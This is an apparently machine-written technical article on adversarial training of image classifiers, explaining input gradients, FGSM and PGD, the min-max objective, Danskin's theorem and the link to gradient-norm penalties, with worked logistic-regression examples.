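# Adversarial training and the gradient-based generation of hard training inputs

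## Loss gradients, hard inputs and adversarial examples

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An algorithm slightly alters each training input to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network then trains on the altered input with the original label. The method grew out of research on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

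A network's error depends on its input as well as its parameters, so the gradient of the error with respect to a training input gives a direction in which to change that input to increase the error. A developer could alternate between moving inputs in that direction and training the network on the results, simply to give it harder examples, without being concerned about anyone trying to fool it. This method is very similar to adversarial training. Whether the two are the same depends on how a few terms are defined and on what "the same" means.

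### Two gradients from one backward pass

A neural network turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible class. Its weights, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine how it does this. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

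Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The weight gradient, ∂L/∂θ, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient with the chain rule, starting from the loss and working back through the layers. At the first layer, one more application of the chain rule gives the input gradient, ∂L/∂x, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the input, with the weights held fixed. A diagram in the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) shows a single backward pass producing both gradients. The training algorithm in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses both gradients from each backward pass, changing the weights to lower the loss and the images to raise it.

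A classifier with two inputs and two weights can illustrate the weight gradient and the input gradient. If the weights are (2, −1) and the input is (1, 1), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. A positive score means class A, which is the correct class. The loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.31, and its derivative with respect to the score is −0.27. Multiplying this derivative by the input gives the weight gradient, (−0.27, −0.27), and multiplying it by the weights gives the input gradient, (−0.54, 0.27). Subtracting the weight gradient from the weights lowers the loss to 0.19. Keeping the original weights and shifting each input by 0.25 in the direction of its gradient's sign, to (0.75, 1.25), raises the loss to 0.58.

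In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an attacker who runs the procedure that trains the network, but takes gradients with respect to the input and increases the loss.

### Hard inputs and adversarial examples

Input updating means moving a training input one or more steps along the input gradient to raise its loss. The aim is to produce a hard input, meaning one with high loss under the current network, whether or not the network misclassifies it. Hardness in this sense depends on both the input and the network's current state, so it can vanish after a few more training steps. Some researchers use the word for a more lasting property. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rank training images by how often the network misclassifies them over the course of training.

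An adversarial example has to meet stricter conditions. It must lie within a small permitted distance of a real input and have the same true label, and the network must get it wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this formally using a labelling oracle O, an idealised judge that returns the true label of any image. If the network f classifies a real input x correctly, so that f(x) = O(x), then an altered input x* is an adversarial example when f(x*) ≠ f(x) and the distance between x* and x is at most ε. They do not list O(x*) = O(x) as a condition, but assume that the distance limit guarantees it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also require a wrong answer and a limited distance without checking the true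 label.

A hard input is not always an adversarial example. In the small classifier above, the input at (0.75, 1.25) has nearly twice its original loss, but its score is still 0.25 and the answer is still correct. A shift of 0.5 instead of 0.25 takes the score to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong and the input an adversarial example. The same distinction applies to real networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports an adversarially trained image classifier whose clean accuracy (on unaltered test images) was 87.3% and whose robust accuracy (under a stated attack, here one of seven gradient steps) was 50.0%. Half the attacked images were therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Adversarial training still uses such images, and much of what it trains on is more accurately called hard inputs, because it selects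 inputs for high loss whether or not the classifier gets them wrong.

The second case is an unaltered photograph. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of these for a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and kept only those that two ResNet-50 classifiers, a standard design, got wrong while giving the right class at most 15% confidence. People then checked the remaining pictures. The set includes 80 of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures. A different network, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while the graduate students who served as human judges scored roughly 90%. Those results are now historical, but *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) still uses the set to test models that combine vision and language.

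Despite the title, these photographs are hard inputs and not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because nobody made them by perturbing a nearby original. The distinction matters in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. It also seems that training on naturally hard images can reduce robust accuracy, which training on gradient-generated hard images improves. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered it to 49.71%.

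In the third case, the change alters what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Because this change is within the permitted distance, the two formal conditions count a network as fooled if it correctly predicts "5" and as robust if it still predicts "3". Training on this image with its old label would teach the network to misclassify it. An unchanged true label therefore has to be a separate condition, because the distance limit does not guarantee it.

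### Norms and the perturbation budget

A norm measures the distance between the original and perturbed inputs. The perturbation, δ, is the list of changes to the input. Its max norm is the size of the largest change, and its Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm allowed. For CIFAR-10 the usual choice is a max norm of 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, independently of the others. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also point out that a budget above 0.5 makes no sense, because an attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could classify correctly.

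Norms only roughly measure how different two images look to people. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and the change had the same Euclidean norm as random noise that left the bird clearly visible.

Such small budgets do so much damage because the effects of changing each input add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a linear score with n inputs whose weights have average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss, the score shifts by ε × m × n. In the two-input classifier this is 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75, the drop from 1 to 0.25. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so individually invisible changes can together shift the score a lot. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its changes push the score in different directions and mostly cancel.

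### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes one step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves up or down by the full budget. This gives the worst perturbation within the max-norm budget for a linear classifier, and an often effective approximation of it for a deep network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one step raised a network's test error from about 1% to 89.4%.

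Projected gradient descent with K steps, or PGD-K, replaces the one long step with several shorter ones of size α. It recomputes the input gradient at each new point:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xₜ)), for t = 0, 1, …, K − 1

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step moves the input outside the budget around the original x, projection returns it to the nearest permitted point. Under the max norm, this means clipping each pixel's total change to between −ε and ε. The starting point x₀ is usually a random point inside the budget. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with K = 7, using steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very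 similar losses, which is good evidence that gradient-based search does not routinely miss perturbations with much higher loss.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote down the objective that most later work has adopted:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep that loss low. Adversarial training, strictly defined, means choosing weights to solve this problem. The experiments in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) use the formula unchanged, with a max-norm budget.

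For each batch, the algorithm runs PGD on the inputs with the weights frozen, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed inputs with the perturbations frozen. It is not obvious that this works, because the best perturbation changes with the weights and the training step does not account for that. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the method when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because the weight gradient there gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, since the networks' loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout training.

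Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 0.00% for an ordinarily trained network that Shafahi and colleagues tested in the same way. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached 74% against a stronger set of attacks, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still judged networks far less robust than human vision. These accuracy figures are upper limits on true robustness, because a failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

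### Hard example mining among noisy inputs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that they had perturbed by optimisation until a network misclassified them. They compared their method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which developers find the training examples that the current model handles badly and train on them more. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) later applied this kind of selection during the training of object detectors. Unlike mining, which selects from existing images, Szegedy and colleagues' method created new ones.

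They also trained on adversarial examples, keeping a pool that they continually refreshed and mixed into the original data. Test error on MNIST fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. But they saw the gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the input. Their search was also slow because it needed many gradient computations per image.

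FGSM made adversarial inputs quick to generate, so Goodfellow and colleagues could recompute them for the current network at every training step. Their loss gave half the weight to clean inputs and half to FGSM inputs. They described the result as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs". The noisy inputs are all the points within the perturbation budget around each training image, and FGSM uses the gradient to find a hard one directly.

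Control experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues show how much depends on the gradient. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, while a larger network with adversarial training misclassified 17.9%. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) reports that networks misclassified only about 2.2% of a million digits produced with small random distortions, which suggests why training on random noise helps so little. The comparison with mining therefore holds if "mining" includes constructing examples as well as finding them. It doesn't specify where the label comes from, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that the procedure copies it from the nearby original.

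### Four senses of "the same"

Input updating and adversarial training perform identical arithmetic on the input under certain conditions on the step, the budget and the label. Even then, their training objectives may differ. A developer can put FGSM inputs into the half-clean loss of Goodfellow and colleagues or into the purely worst-case loss of Mądry and colleagues, and different weights minimise the two losses.

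They might also produce networks with the same weights, or at least the same accuracy and sensitivity (how much the loss or output changes for a small change of input). To a first approximation, training on updated inputs acts as a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Finally, they might take the same amount of computation. The algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 minutes for training with PGD-7, and the two networks had accuracies of 46.8% and 45.8% against the same 20-step attack.

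## When updating inputs and generating adversarial examples are the same computation

Input updating and adversarial training both alternate between changing the inputs and changing the weights. The table compares the simplest form of input updating with PGD-K adversarial training. In both columns, g is the input gradient, α is the input step size, η is the learning rate for the weights, and Π is projection back into the budget.

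| Line | Input updating | Adversarial training with PGD-K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take a training input x with label y | take a training input x with label y |
| 2 | x′ ← x | x′ ← a random point within ε of x |
| 3 | repeat lines 4 and 5 K times | repeat lines 4 and 5 K times |
| 4 | g ← ∂L/∂x at (θ, x′, y) | g ← ∂L/∂x at (θ, x′, y) |
| 5 | x′ ← x′ + α · g | x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(g)) |
| 6 | θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ at (θ, x′, y) | θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ at (θ, x′, y) |
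| 7 | store x′ in place of x | discard x′ and keep x |

The input gradient in line 4 and the weight update in line 6 are identical. The columns differ in where the search starts, how it steps, and what happens to the altered input afterwards. The random start is optional, and FGSM is the special case in which x′ starts at x, K is 1 and α equals ε. Input updating is the same computation as adversarial training when seven conditions hold:

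1. Each input step raises the loss on the original label.
2. The weights stay fixed while the input moves.
3. The input stays within a budget around the original.
4. The shape of the step matches the norm that defines the budget.
5. The loop takes enough steps to come near the highest loss within the budget.
6. The search runs again for the current weights each time the input comes up.
7. The input is continuous, so a small step along the gradient gives another valid input.

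The direction that increases the loss depends on the label. Adversarial training uses the original label, but a developer without reliable labels might use the class the network currently predicts. The two are the same for a correctly classified input, but using the predicted class would push a misclassified input back towards the right answer, making it easier to classify. Keeping the original label assumes that the update has not changed what the input shows.

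With the weights fixed, every input step climbs the same loss surface. If the weights changed between two input steps, the result might not be especially hard for either the old network or the new one. The search has to run again later in training because an input that was hard for an earlier version of the network may have become easy. Continuity matters because the input has to change in small steps. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad".

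### One input moved in several ways

The other conditions are easier to see in the earlier two-input classifier, a logistic regression model. The margin is the score, w · x + b, multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the answer is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). As before, w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1), with b = 0 and label +1, so the input gradient is (−0.538, 0.269) to three decimal places. A max-norm budget of 0.25 lets each number in the input range from 0.75 to 1.25, so the permitted inputs fill a square centred on (1, 1).

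| Change to the input | New input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.313 |
| One plain gradient step, α = 0.25 | (0.866, 1.067) | 0.664 | 0.415 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | (0.75, 1.25) | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| Three plain steps, clipped to the square | (0.75, 1.25) | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| Three plain steps, not clipped | (0.475, 1.262) | −0.312 | 0.861 |
| Worst case for a Euclidean budget of 0.25 | (0.776, 1.112) | 0.441 | 0.497 |

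The plain gradient step moves the first number twice as far as the second, because the first weight is twice as large. It uses about half of the first number's budget and a quarter of the second's. When the loop repeats the step and clips the result, the first number reaches its limit on the second step and the second number on the third. The input ends up at the same corner that FGSM reached in one step.

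Without clipping, the third step moves the input across the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. The model now misclassifies the input, but its first number has changed by 0.525, more than twice the budget, so it is a hard input but not an adversarial example for this budget. Further steps would keep raising the loss without limit, and the input could end up far from anything that deserves the label +1.

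The budget must also stay centred on the original input. If the loop stores x′ and the next pass centres the budget on x′, the input can drift by another ε on every pass through the data. Ten passes could move it by 10ε even though no single pass moved it by more than ε.

In this example, no change within the max-norm budget can make the model wrong, because reaching the decision boundary requires changing at least one of the two numbers by 1/3 or more. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the problem of finding the highest loss within a fixed budget, as adversarial training does, from the problem of finding the smallest change that alters the network's answer. A developer who updates an input only until the network gets it wrong is roughly solving the second problem.

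A plain gradient step followed by clipping also gives the same result as FGSM if the step is large enough to push every number past its limit, as Cevher shows in the lecture slides for *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). Clipping then leaves each number exactly ε from where it started, in the direction of its gradient's sign. In the example, this happens for any step size α above 0.93. In an image, a pixel with a very small gradient would need a very large α, and a pixel with zero gradient does not move under either method.

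### Why FGSM is exact for this model

In a linear model, changing the input by δ changes the score by w · δ, whatever the starting point. The loss always falls as the margin rises, so the worst δ is the one that lowers the margin most. The max norm limits the change to each number in the input separately, so each change can be chosen on its own. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) works this out for a linear model with logistic loss. For label +1, the worst change is −ε where the weight is positive and +ε where it is negative, and for label −1 the signs are reversed. FGSM makes exactly these changes.

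Each weight contributes ε times its absolute value to the fall in the margin. The total is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights (3 in the example). The maximisation then disappears from the training objective, leaving an ordinary formula:

worst-case loss = log(1 + e^(−(margin − ε‖w‖₁)))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form and tested the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99%. Researchers still use logistic regression because its inner problem has an exact solution. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), for example, studies how gradient descent behaves on this objective, which is convex in the weights.

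The same argument works for other norms. The dual norm of the weights is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause, and the margin falls by ε times this amount. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this relationship for an arbitrary norm. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. In the example, the Euclidean norm of the weights is √5 (about 2.236), so a Euclidean budget of 0.25 lowers the margin by 0.559, to 0.441. If the budget instead limits the sum of the absolute changes, the strongest attack changes only the input with the largest weight, giving (0.75, 1) and a margin of 0.5. Cevher notes that for images, this kind of budget leads to sparse attacks, which change few pixels.

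The most effective single step therefore depends on the norm. Under a Euclidean budget it follows the plain gradient, scaled to length ε, and under a max-norm budget it follows the gradient's sign. A step that doesn't suit the norm can still reach the right point if the loop repeats it and projects correctly, as the clipped plain steps did, but this may take many more repetitions. Mądry and colleagues give a practical reason for using sign steps with a max-norm budget: the step size is easier to choose. Each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by α, regardless of the gradient's size.

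Projection must keep an altered image within the allowed distance of the original and keep its pixel values within the valid range, usually 0 to 1. Under the max norm, clipping enforces both limits. Under the Euclidean norm, Liang and colleagues show that applying the two projections one after the other gives an image that meets both limits. More complicated distance measures, such as those meant to match human perception, usually have no formula for the projection, so standard PGD does not apply.

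### Searching for the maximum in a deep network

In a deep network the input gradient changes as the input moves, so one step along the sign of the first gradient may miss the worst corner and fall well short of the maximum loss. More steps usually find higher losses. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 56.1% accurate against FGSM, about ten percentage points more than against 20 steps of PGD. Their MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against one run of 40 steps, but 89.3% accurate when the attacker kept the best result from 20 runs of 100 steps.

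It is hard to know when to stop searching for a stronger adversarial example. Liang and colleagues ran two of the attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used testing package, for much longer than usual on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The number of steps needed to find the best result varied from image to image, and the package's default limits mostly ended the search too early. Training loops usually allow even fewer steps than tests do. However, Mądry and colleagues found in restart experiments that most runs ended at similar losses, so stopping at a local maximum may do little harm if the search reaches one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes adversarial training as an approximation to the worst-case objective. The quality of that approximation depends on factors that include the strength of the attack and the number of restarts.

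Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss a perturbation that causes a wrong answer. Cevher illustrates this with a four-class problem in which the first class is correct. If the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, it is wrong, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.71. If it gives them probabilities of 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, it is right, but its loss is 1.35. Maximising the loss would select the second case, which is a harder input but not an adversarial example.

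Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, question the use of one loss to update both the input and the weights. Their alternative moves the input to raise the score of a wrong class as far as possible above that of the correct class, then updates the weights with cross-entropy as usual. Cevher reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 with ten search steps for each method. Ordinary adversarial training peaked at 46.7% accuracy against PGD-10 but fell to 39.9% by the end, while the alternative peaked at 45.7% and finished at 45.4%. Raising the training loss is therefore one reasonable way to attack a network, but possibly not the best one for training.

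### A price on distance instead of a limit

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, change the search problem so that gradient ascent can solve it reliably. They remove the fixed budget and charge for distance. For each training input x, their algorithm looks for the x′ that maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − γ · c(x′, x)

where c is the cost of moving from x to x′, and γ is the price per unit of cost. A high price keeps x′ close to x.

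Suppose the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance. A small move δ then raises the loss by about g · δ and incurs a penalty of (γ/2)‖δ‖². The difference is largest when δ = g/γ, so to first order each input moves by its gradient divided by γ. This is a plain gradient step with α = 1/γ, as in the left-hand column of the first table. (The experiments of Sinha and colleagues use the full squared distance, for which the move is g/(2γ).) A developer who takes one small plain step without an explicit budget is therefore already doing something close to this version of adversarial training.

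In the logistic regression example, γ = 4 gives the plain step with α = 0.25 and a margin of 0.664. The exact maximum of the penalised objective is a little further out, at about (0.816, 1.092), where the margin is 0.540 and the loss is 0.459. This is because the gradient grows as the margin shrinks, so moving slightly past the plain step increases the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

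The penalty also moves inputs more when their loss is easy to raise, and barely alters those that the model already classifies correctly with confidence. For example, a second input, (3, 1), with the same label has a margin of 5 and a gradient about 40 times smaller than the gradient at (1, 1). To first order, the penalty version moves it about 40 times less, whereas FGSM, which uses a fixed budget, moves both inputs by the full 0.25 in each number.

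The penalised search has a single peak if the loss is smooth enough and the penalty weight γ is large enough. "Smooth" here means that, for some constant s, moving the input by some distance changes the input gradient by at most s times that distance. With half the squared distance as the penalty, the objective is strongly concave whenever γ is greater than s, so gradient ascent converges quickly to the peak from any starting point. For the logistic regression model, s is a quarter of the squared Euclidean norm of the weights, or 1.25, so γ = 4 easily satisfies the condition.

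Many deep networks do not satisfy the strong concavity condition for any value of the penalty γ. They often use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The kink at zero makes the gradient jump. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They recommend exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the kink with a smooth curve. On MNIST, they trained an ELU network with γ at about 0.37, and the objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to allow larger perturbations, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images.

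Sinha and colleagues bound the average loss on any data within distance ρ of the true distribution. With high probability, this loss is at most γρ, plus the average penalised maximum over the training set, plus a statistical error that shrinks as the training set grows. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average transport cost of moving the inputs in one to match the other, so the bound covers an attacker who moves every input a little or a few inputs a long way. It does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular input. Sinha and colleagues also warn that the statistical error may be too large for the bound to be useful in security-critical applications.

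They took 15 gradient steps per input, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. On MNIST, the network matched or beat networks trained with FGSM and PGD against small perturbations. Against large perturbations, it did worse than networks trained with a max-norm budget. The theory no longer applied there, and they describe their method in that range as a heuristic like the others.

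### Treating the altered input as a constant

Line 6 of both loops treats x′ as ordinary data, although x′ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem (1966) gives the conditions under which the weight update can ignore this dependence.

Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss for one input, that is, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. Suppose the loss has a continuous weight gradient and exactly one perturbation, δ*, attains the maximum. Then

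∂φ/∂θ = ∂L/∂θ at (θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss directly, and also indirectly by moving the worst input. The indirect effect is zero to first order. If the worst input lies inside the budget, it is at a peak of the loss, so moving it slightly barely changes the loss. If it lies on the edge, the loss could rise further only in directions that the budget rules out.

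The logistic regression example confirms this. Differentiating the closed formula for the worst-case loss, including the term ε‖w‖₁, gives a weight gradient of (−0.328, −0.547). Treating (0.75, 1.25) as a fixed training input and computing the ordinary weight gradient gives the same result. The worst corner depends only on the signs of the weights, so it doesn't move until a weight changes sign.

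Goodfellow and colleagues saw a possible weakness in ignoring how the perturbation depends on the weights. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on FGSM inputs cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the weights. They also tried perturbations that change smoothly, such as adding a scaled gradient, and included this change in the weight update. These improved the network less, which they suggest may be because the resulting inputs were not as hard. When the perturbation is the exact and unique maximizer of the loss, Danskin's theorem implies that its change with the weights has no effect on the loss, at least to first order.

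Line 6 trains only on the altered input, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the clean and altered losses. *Invariant Backpropagation* (Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues, 2015) shows that averaging at budget ε is equivalent, to first order, to training only on altered inputs at budget ε/2. In the example, the average of the two losses is 0.445, and the loss on the FGSM input at half the budget, 0.125, is 0.429. Training only on the altered input saves about 20% of the training time, because the algorithm no longer needs a weight gradient for the clean input.

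### Ties and unfinished searches

Even with a smooth loss, the maximum must be unique as well as exact for the weight update to work as intended. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that a small step against the weight gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

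Cevher gives a simpler case with a single weight θ, a loss of θδ, and δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. There, every δ gives the same loss, so a search may return δ = 1. The weight gradient is then 1, so gradient descent moves θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss. If the search returned δ = −1, gradient descent would move θ above zero, which would also raise it.

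In both cases, several perturbations are equally bad, but the update responds to only one of them. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to another for the same input. Latorre and colleagues find several perturbations and combine their weight gradients into a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training and made training more stable. Yet ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. According to Cevher, the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

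An unfinished search can do more damage than a tie. Liang and colleagues describe a network with one weight θ, one training input at 0 with target output 0, and a worst-case loss equal to the maximum of max(θx′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the weight gradient is 2, so an update there would shrink the weight. But the input gradient at x′ = 0 is zero, so a search that starts from the original input never moves. The weight gradient there is also zero, so training stops with a measured loss of 0 and a true worst-case loss of 1. A random start would help only if it fell to the right of 0, because the ReLU makes the loss flat to the left as well.

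Most failures are less extreme. After a weak search, the weight update lowers the loss at the input the search found, but another allowed input may have a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that the update is still useful because a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, and Danskin's theorem can be applied to an attacker confined to that region. This argument also requires the maximum to be unique, and it doesn't show that the update protects against perturbations elsewhere in the budget.

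The penalty version has a stronger guarantee. When the objective is strongly concave, the maximum is unique, and Sinha and colleagues prove that stopping the search slightly short of it adds an error to their convergence bound. This error is proportional to the shortfall and does not accumulate over training. More generally, *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem that uses approximate maximisers instead of exact ones.

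Outside these cases, developers mostly rely on experience. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) applies adversarial training to energy forecasts with missing data. It acknowledges that Danskin's theorem requires a unique optimum, which the search may not find, but uses the resulting gradients because they have been useful in practice.

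## How training on updated inputs lowers a network's sensitivity

The norm of the input gradient measures a network's sensitivity at a given input. To a first approximation, the loss on an updated input equals the loss on the original input plus a multiple of this norm. Training on updated inputs therefore lowers sensitivity, even though the training code contains no explicit term for the norm.

### The worst perturbation as a gradient penalty

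Write g for the input gradient at a training input x. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the loss from x in a straight line:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g · δ + an error of order ε²

The product g · δ has the same form as the change in score, w · δ, in a linear model, so the same perturbations maximise it. To first order, the FGSM step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ under a max-norm budget, and a step along g raises it by ε‖g‖₂ under a Euclidean budget. For any norm, the largest rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖*, so

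worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖*

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) proves this as a lemma. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder et al., 2018) derives the same formula and concludes that one-step adversarial training adds a penalty on the average gradient norm over the training set.

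For the two-input classifier at (1, 1) with a budget of 0.25, the formula underestimates the worst-case loss. ‖g‖₁ is 0.538 + 0.269 = 0.807, so the formula gives a loss of 0.313 + 0.25 × 0.807 = 0.515, while the true value is 0.576.

| Max-norm budget | First-order prediction | True worst-case loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.515 | 0.576 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.974 | 0.257 |

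Doubling the budget roughly quadruples the error, as expected for an error of order ε². All the predictions are too low because the gradient grows as the margin shrinks. Adding a second-order term for this curvature raises the prediction at 0.25 to 0.570.

*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) links adversarial training of two-class classifiers to a problem with a nonlocal penalty, which depends on the classifier's values some distance from the training input and not only on its gradient there.

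### Double backpropagation and DataGrad

The loss of Goodfellow and colleagues gives half its weight to the clean input. Averaging L and L + ε‖g‖* gives

L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖*

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 that, for small ε, training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs amounts to penalising the dual norm of the input gradient with weight ε/2. Training on the perturbed inputs alone gives a weight of ε.

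Penalising the input gradient is an older idea than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in 1991 to help networks generalise to new data. Their method, double backpropagation, computes the input gradient in one backward pass, then works back through that calculation in a second pass to find how the penalty changes with the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify double backpropagation with training on Euclidean perturbations, which would penalise ‖g‖₂. According to Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Drucker and LeCun penalised ‖g‖₂², which corresponds to a slightly different attacker, as shown below.

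The second pass is expensive because it involves mixed second derivatives, one for every pair of an input and a weight. In *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) avoid computing them all. Their method, DataGrad, needs only the product of these derivatives with a single vector v, which it estimates from two ordinary weight gradients:

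(∂L/∂θ at x + φv − ∂L/∂θ at x) / φ

Here φ is a small number and v is the derivative of the penalty with respect to g. If the penalty is ‖g‖₁, then v is sign(g), and x + φv is the FGSM input for a budget of φ. Adding this term, with penalty weight λ, to the ordinary weight gradient gives

(1 − λ/φ) · ∂L/∂θ at x + (λ/φ) · ∂L/∂θ at x + φv

When λ equals φ, the algorithm trains only on FGSM inputs. When λ equals φ/2, it weights clean and FGSM inputs equally, which agrees with Proposition 3. So a gradient penalty computed this way is adversarial training with a small step.

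The same formula covers plain gradient steps. If the penalty is ‖g‖₂², then v is 2g, and the altered input is x plus a multiple of the gradient g. The simplest form of input updating takes one small step, αg, with no budget. Training only on the resulting inputs therefore penalises (α/2)‖g‖₂², to first order.

### Why a price on distance gives the squared norm

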